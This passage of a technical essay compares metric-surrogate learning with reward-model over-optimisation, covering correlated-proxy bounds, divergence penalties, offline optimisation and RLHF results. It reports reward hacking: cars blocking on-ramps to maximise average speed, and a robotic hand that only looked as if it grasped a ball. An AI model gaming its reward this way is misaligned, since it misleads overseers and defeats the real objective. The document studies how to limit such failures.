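Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a reward $\tilde R$ a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ on the situations and actions that occur under some base policy. The correlation need not hold elsewhere. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does.

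One of their examples concerns a few self-driving cars that help to regulate traffic. The true objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds are associated with shorter journeys. But a policy that maximises average speed makes the self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moves freely, while the cars queued behind them on the ramps wait indefinitely.

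To limit such failures, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let $G$ be the policy's gain over the base policy in true reward and $\tilde G$ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes. With $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of $\tilde G=1$ and $\chi^2=1$, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

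Chi-squared divergence penalises unusual behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely as before, its contribution to chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio, 1,000, while its contribution to KL divergence grows with the ratio's logarithm, about 7. The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to actions alone or to the situations they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

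The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. For the last penalty, it shows the better result of two versions, one that penalises situations alone and one that penalises situations together with actions. For RLHF, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising situations.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on situations | Trained on true reward |
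|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did severe harm on every task. The chi-squared penalty prevented this, but on the pandemic task it achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Its advantage over KL in RLHF is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found using the true reward. A designer who could not measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way.

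For a learned surrogate, the natural base is the predictor at the last refit. Each refit restores the correlation around a new base, so the bound supports the short rounds of Algorithm 1. The bound applies only by analogy, because Laidlaw and colleagues assume a reward that is an average over situations and actions, and F1 is not an average. The correlation is also undefined on a flat stretch, as with ReLoss.

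### Offline optimisation, where correction is impossible

Refitting requires new measurements of the true quantity, which in some fields are not available during the search. In offline optimisation, researchers look for an input that maximises an unknown function $g$. For example, the input might be the design of a material and $g$ a desired property of that material. The researchers have only a fixed set of past experiments, so they fit a surrogate to the results once and then search for the input that maximises the surrogate.

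Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, describe how the surrogate predicts erratically away from the data and overestimates some poor designs, which the search then selects. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and there is no chance to correct the error. Even the frozen universal surrogate of Grabocka and colleagues was safer, because anyone could compute the predictor's true loss and notice a failure.

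Existing remedies restrict either the search or the surrogate. Some keep the search near designs that resemble the data. Another takes a few steps uphill on an ordinary surrogate, treats the designs it reaches as unreliable, and retrains the surrogate to give them lower values. Dao and colleagues object that those few steps explore only a small part of the unreliable region.

Their method, IGNITE, instead limits how much the surrogate's average prediction $h(\omega)$ can change when its parameters $\omega$ change slightly. For a small change $\delta$ of length at most $\rho$, the largest effect is approximately

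$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\big|\nabla h(\omega)^\top\delta\big| = \rho\,\lVert\nabla h(\omega)\rVert,$$

so training keeps this gradient below a chosen limit. The reasoning is that if some small change of the parameters would turn the surrogate into the true function, and small changes hardly affect its predictions, then those predictions must already be close to the truth. Adding the method to existing optimisers often improved their results, by up to 9.6%.

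The gradient penalty in LS-ED and ReLoss controls how the surrogate responds to changes in the predictions, whereas IGNITE controls how it responds to changes in its own parameters. IGNITE's argument also assumes that the surrogate's family of functions contains the true one. That assumption fails for F1 and AUC because a continuous network can't reproduce their jumps.

### F1 is cheap to check, human judgement is not

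Learning a metric differs from learning human preferences mainly in how easily and reliably the true quantity can be measured. Given labels and scores, a short program computes F1 exactly, so Algorithm 1 can use a fresh value at every surrogate step. Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons per round in their experiments, all from a simulated judge because human comparisons would have been too expensive.

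Over-optimisation on the first link is easy to detect because a training program can compute F1 exactly on held-out labelled data as often as necessary. It can then stop, or return to an earlier predictor, when F1 falls. The developers of a reward model can also ask people to check for over-optimisation, but only on a small sample and with some delay.

Human judgement is also fallible, so refitting the reward model brings it closer to the judges' mistakes as well as their wishes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. More comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the error. Laidlaw and colleagues met a similar limit in their RLHF experiment, where the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model. They left out the policy trained on that reward because, with enough optimisation, it exploited that reward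 too.

F1 is exact only relative to the labels, which can be wrong. If a bank never discovers some frauds, its data record them as legitimate payments, and a predictor that flags them scores worse. The metric can therefore differ from the real goal here, as it can in other proxy-objective problems.

They also differ in why they need a proxy. RLHF uses a reward model because human judgement is scarce. The judgement doesn't need a derivative, because reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling use only the reward's value for each answer. Surrogate learning needs a proxy because metric values, though plentiful, provide no useful gradient. Flat regions and gradients that point the wrong way are therefore central to surrogate learning, but results on reward models provide little evidence about them. Those results are most relevant to the risk that optimisation leaves the region where the proxy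 was fitted.

### Is every training loss a proxy?

One could object that calling this a proxy problem adds nothing, because every training loss is a surrogate. Cross-entropy stands in for accuracy, and the training set stands in for future data. If both count as cases of Goodhart's law, so does most of machine learning. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises the related complaint that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it becomes very broad.

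The objection is right about noise, because every imperfect measure has a regressional effect and pointing this out does not help anyone design a better surrogate. It is less convincing about the other failures. A network fitted to the metric lacks the proven guarantees of cross-entropy, which is a fixed formula. The network's errors also tend to be largest on outputs it has not yet encountered, and training moves the predictor towards those outputs.

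An adaptive surrogate adds problems that a fixed loss cannot have, since its value does not reliably measure progress and the updates to the surrogate and the predictor can cycle. Extremal failures, however, also occur with frozen surrogates, fixed reward models and offline optimisation, usually more severely, so adaptation is not their source. Refitting is the main remedy for them.

The comparison with other proxies is useful where it suggests something to try. The RLHF results are a reason to test whether keeping a store of old batches helps, and the bound for correlated proxies is a reason to limit how far the predictor moves between refits. Changing the surrogate won't narrow the gap between F1 and what a bank needs, so the bank would do better to choose a different metric.
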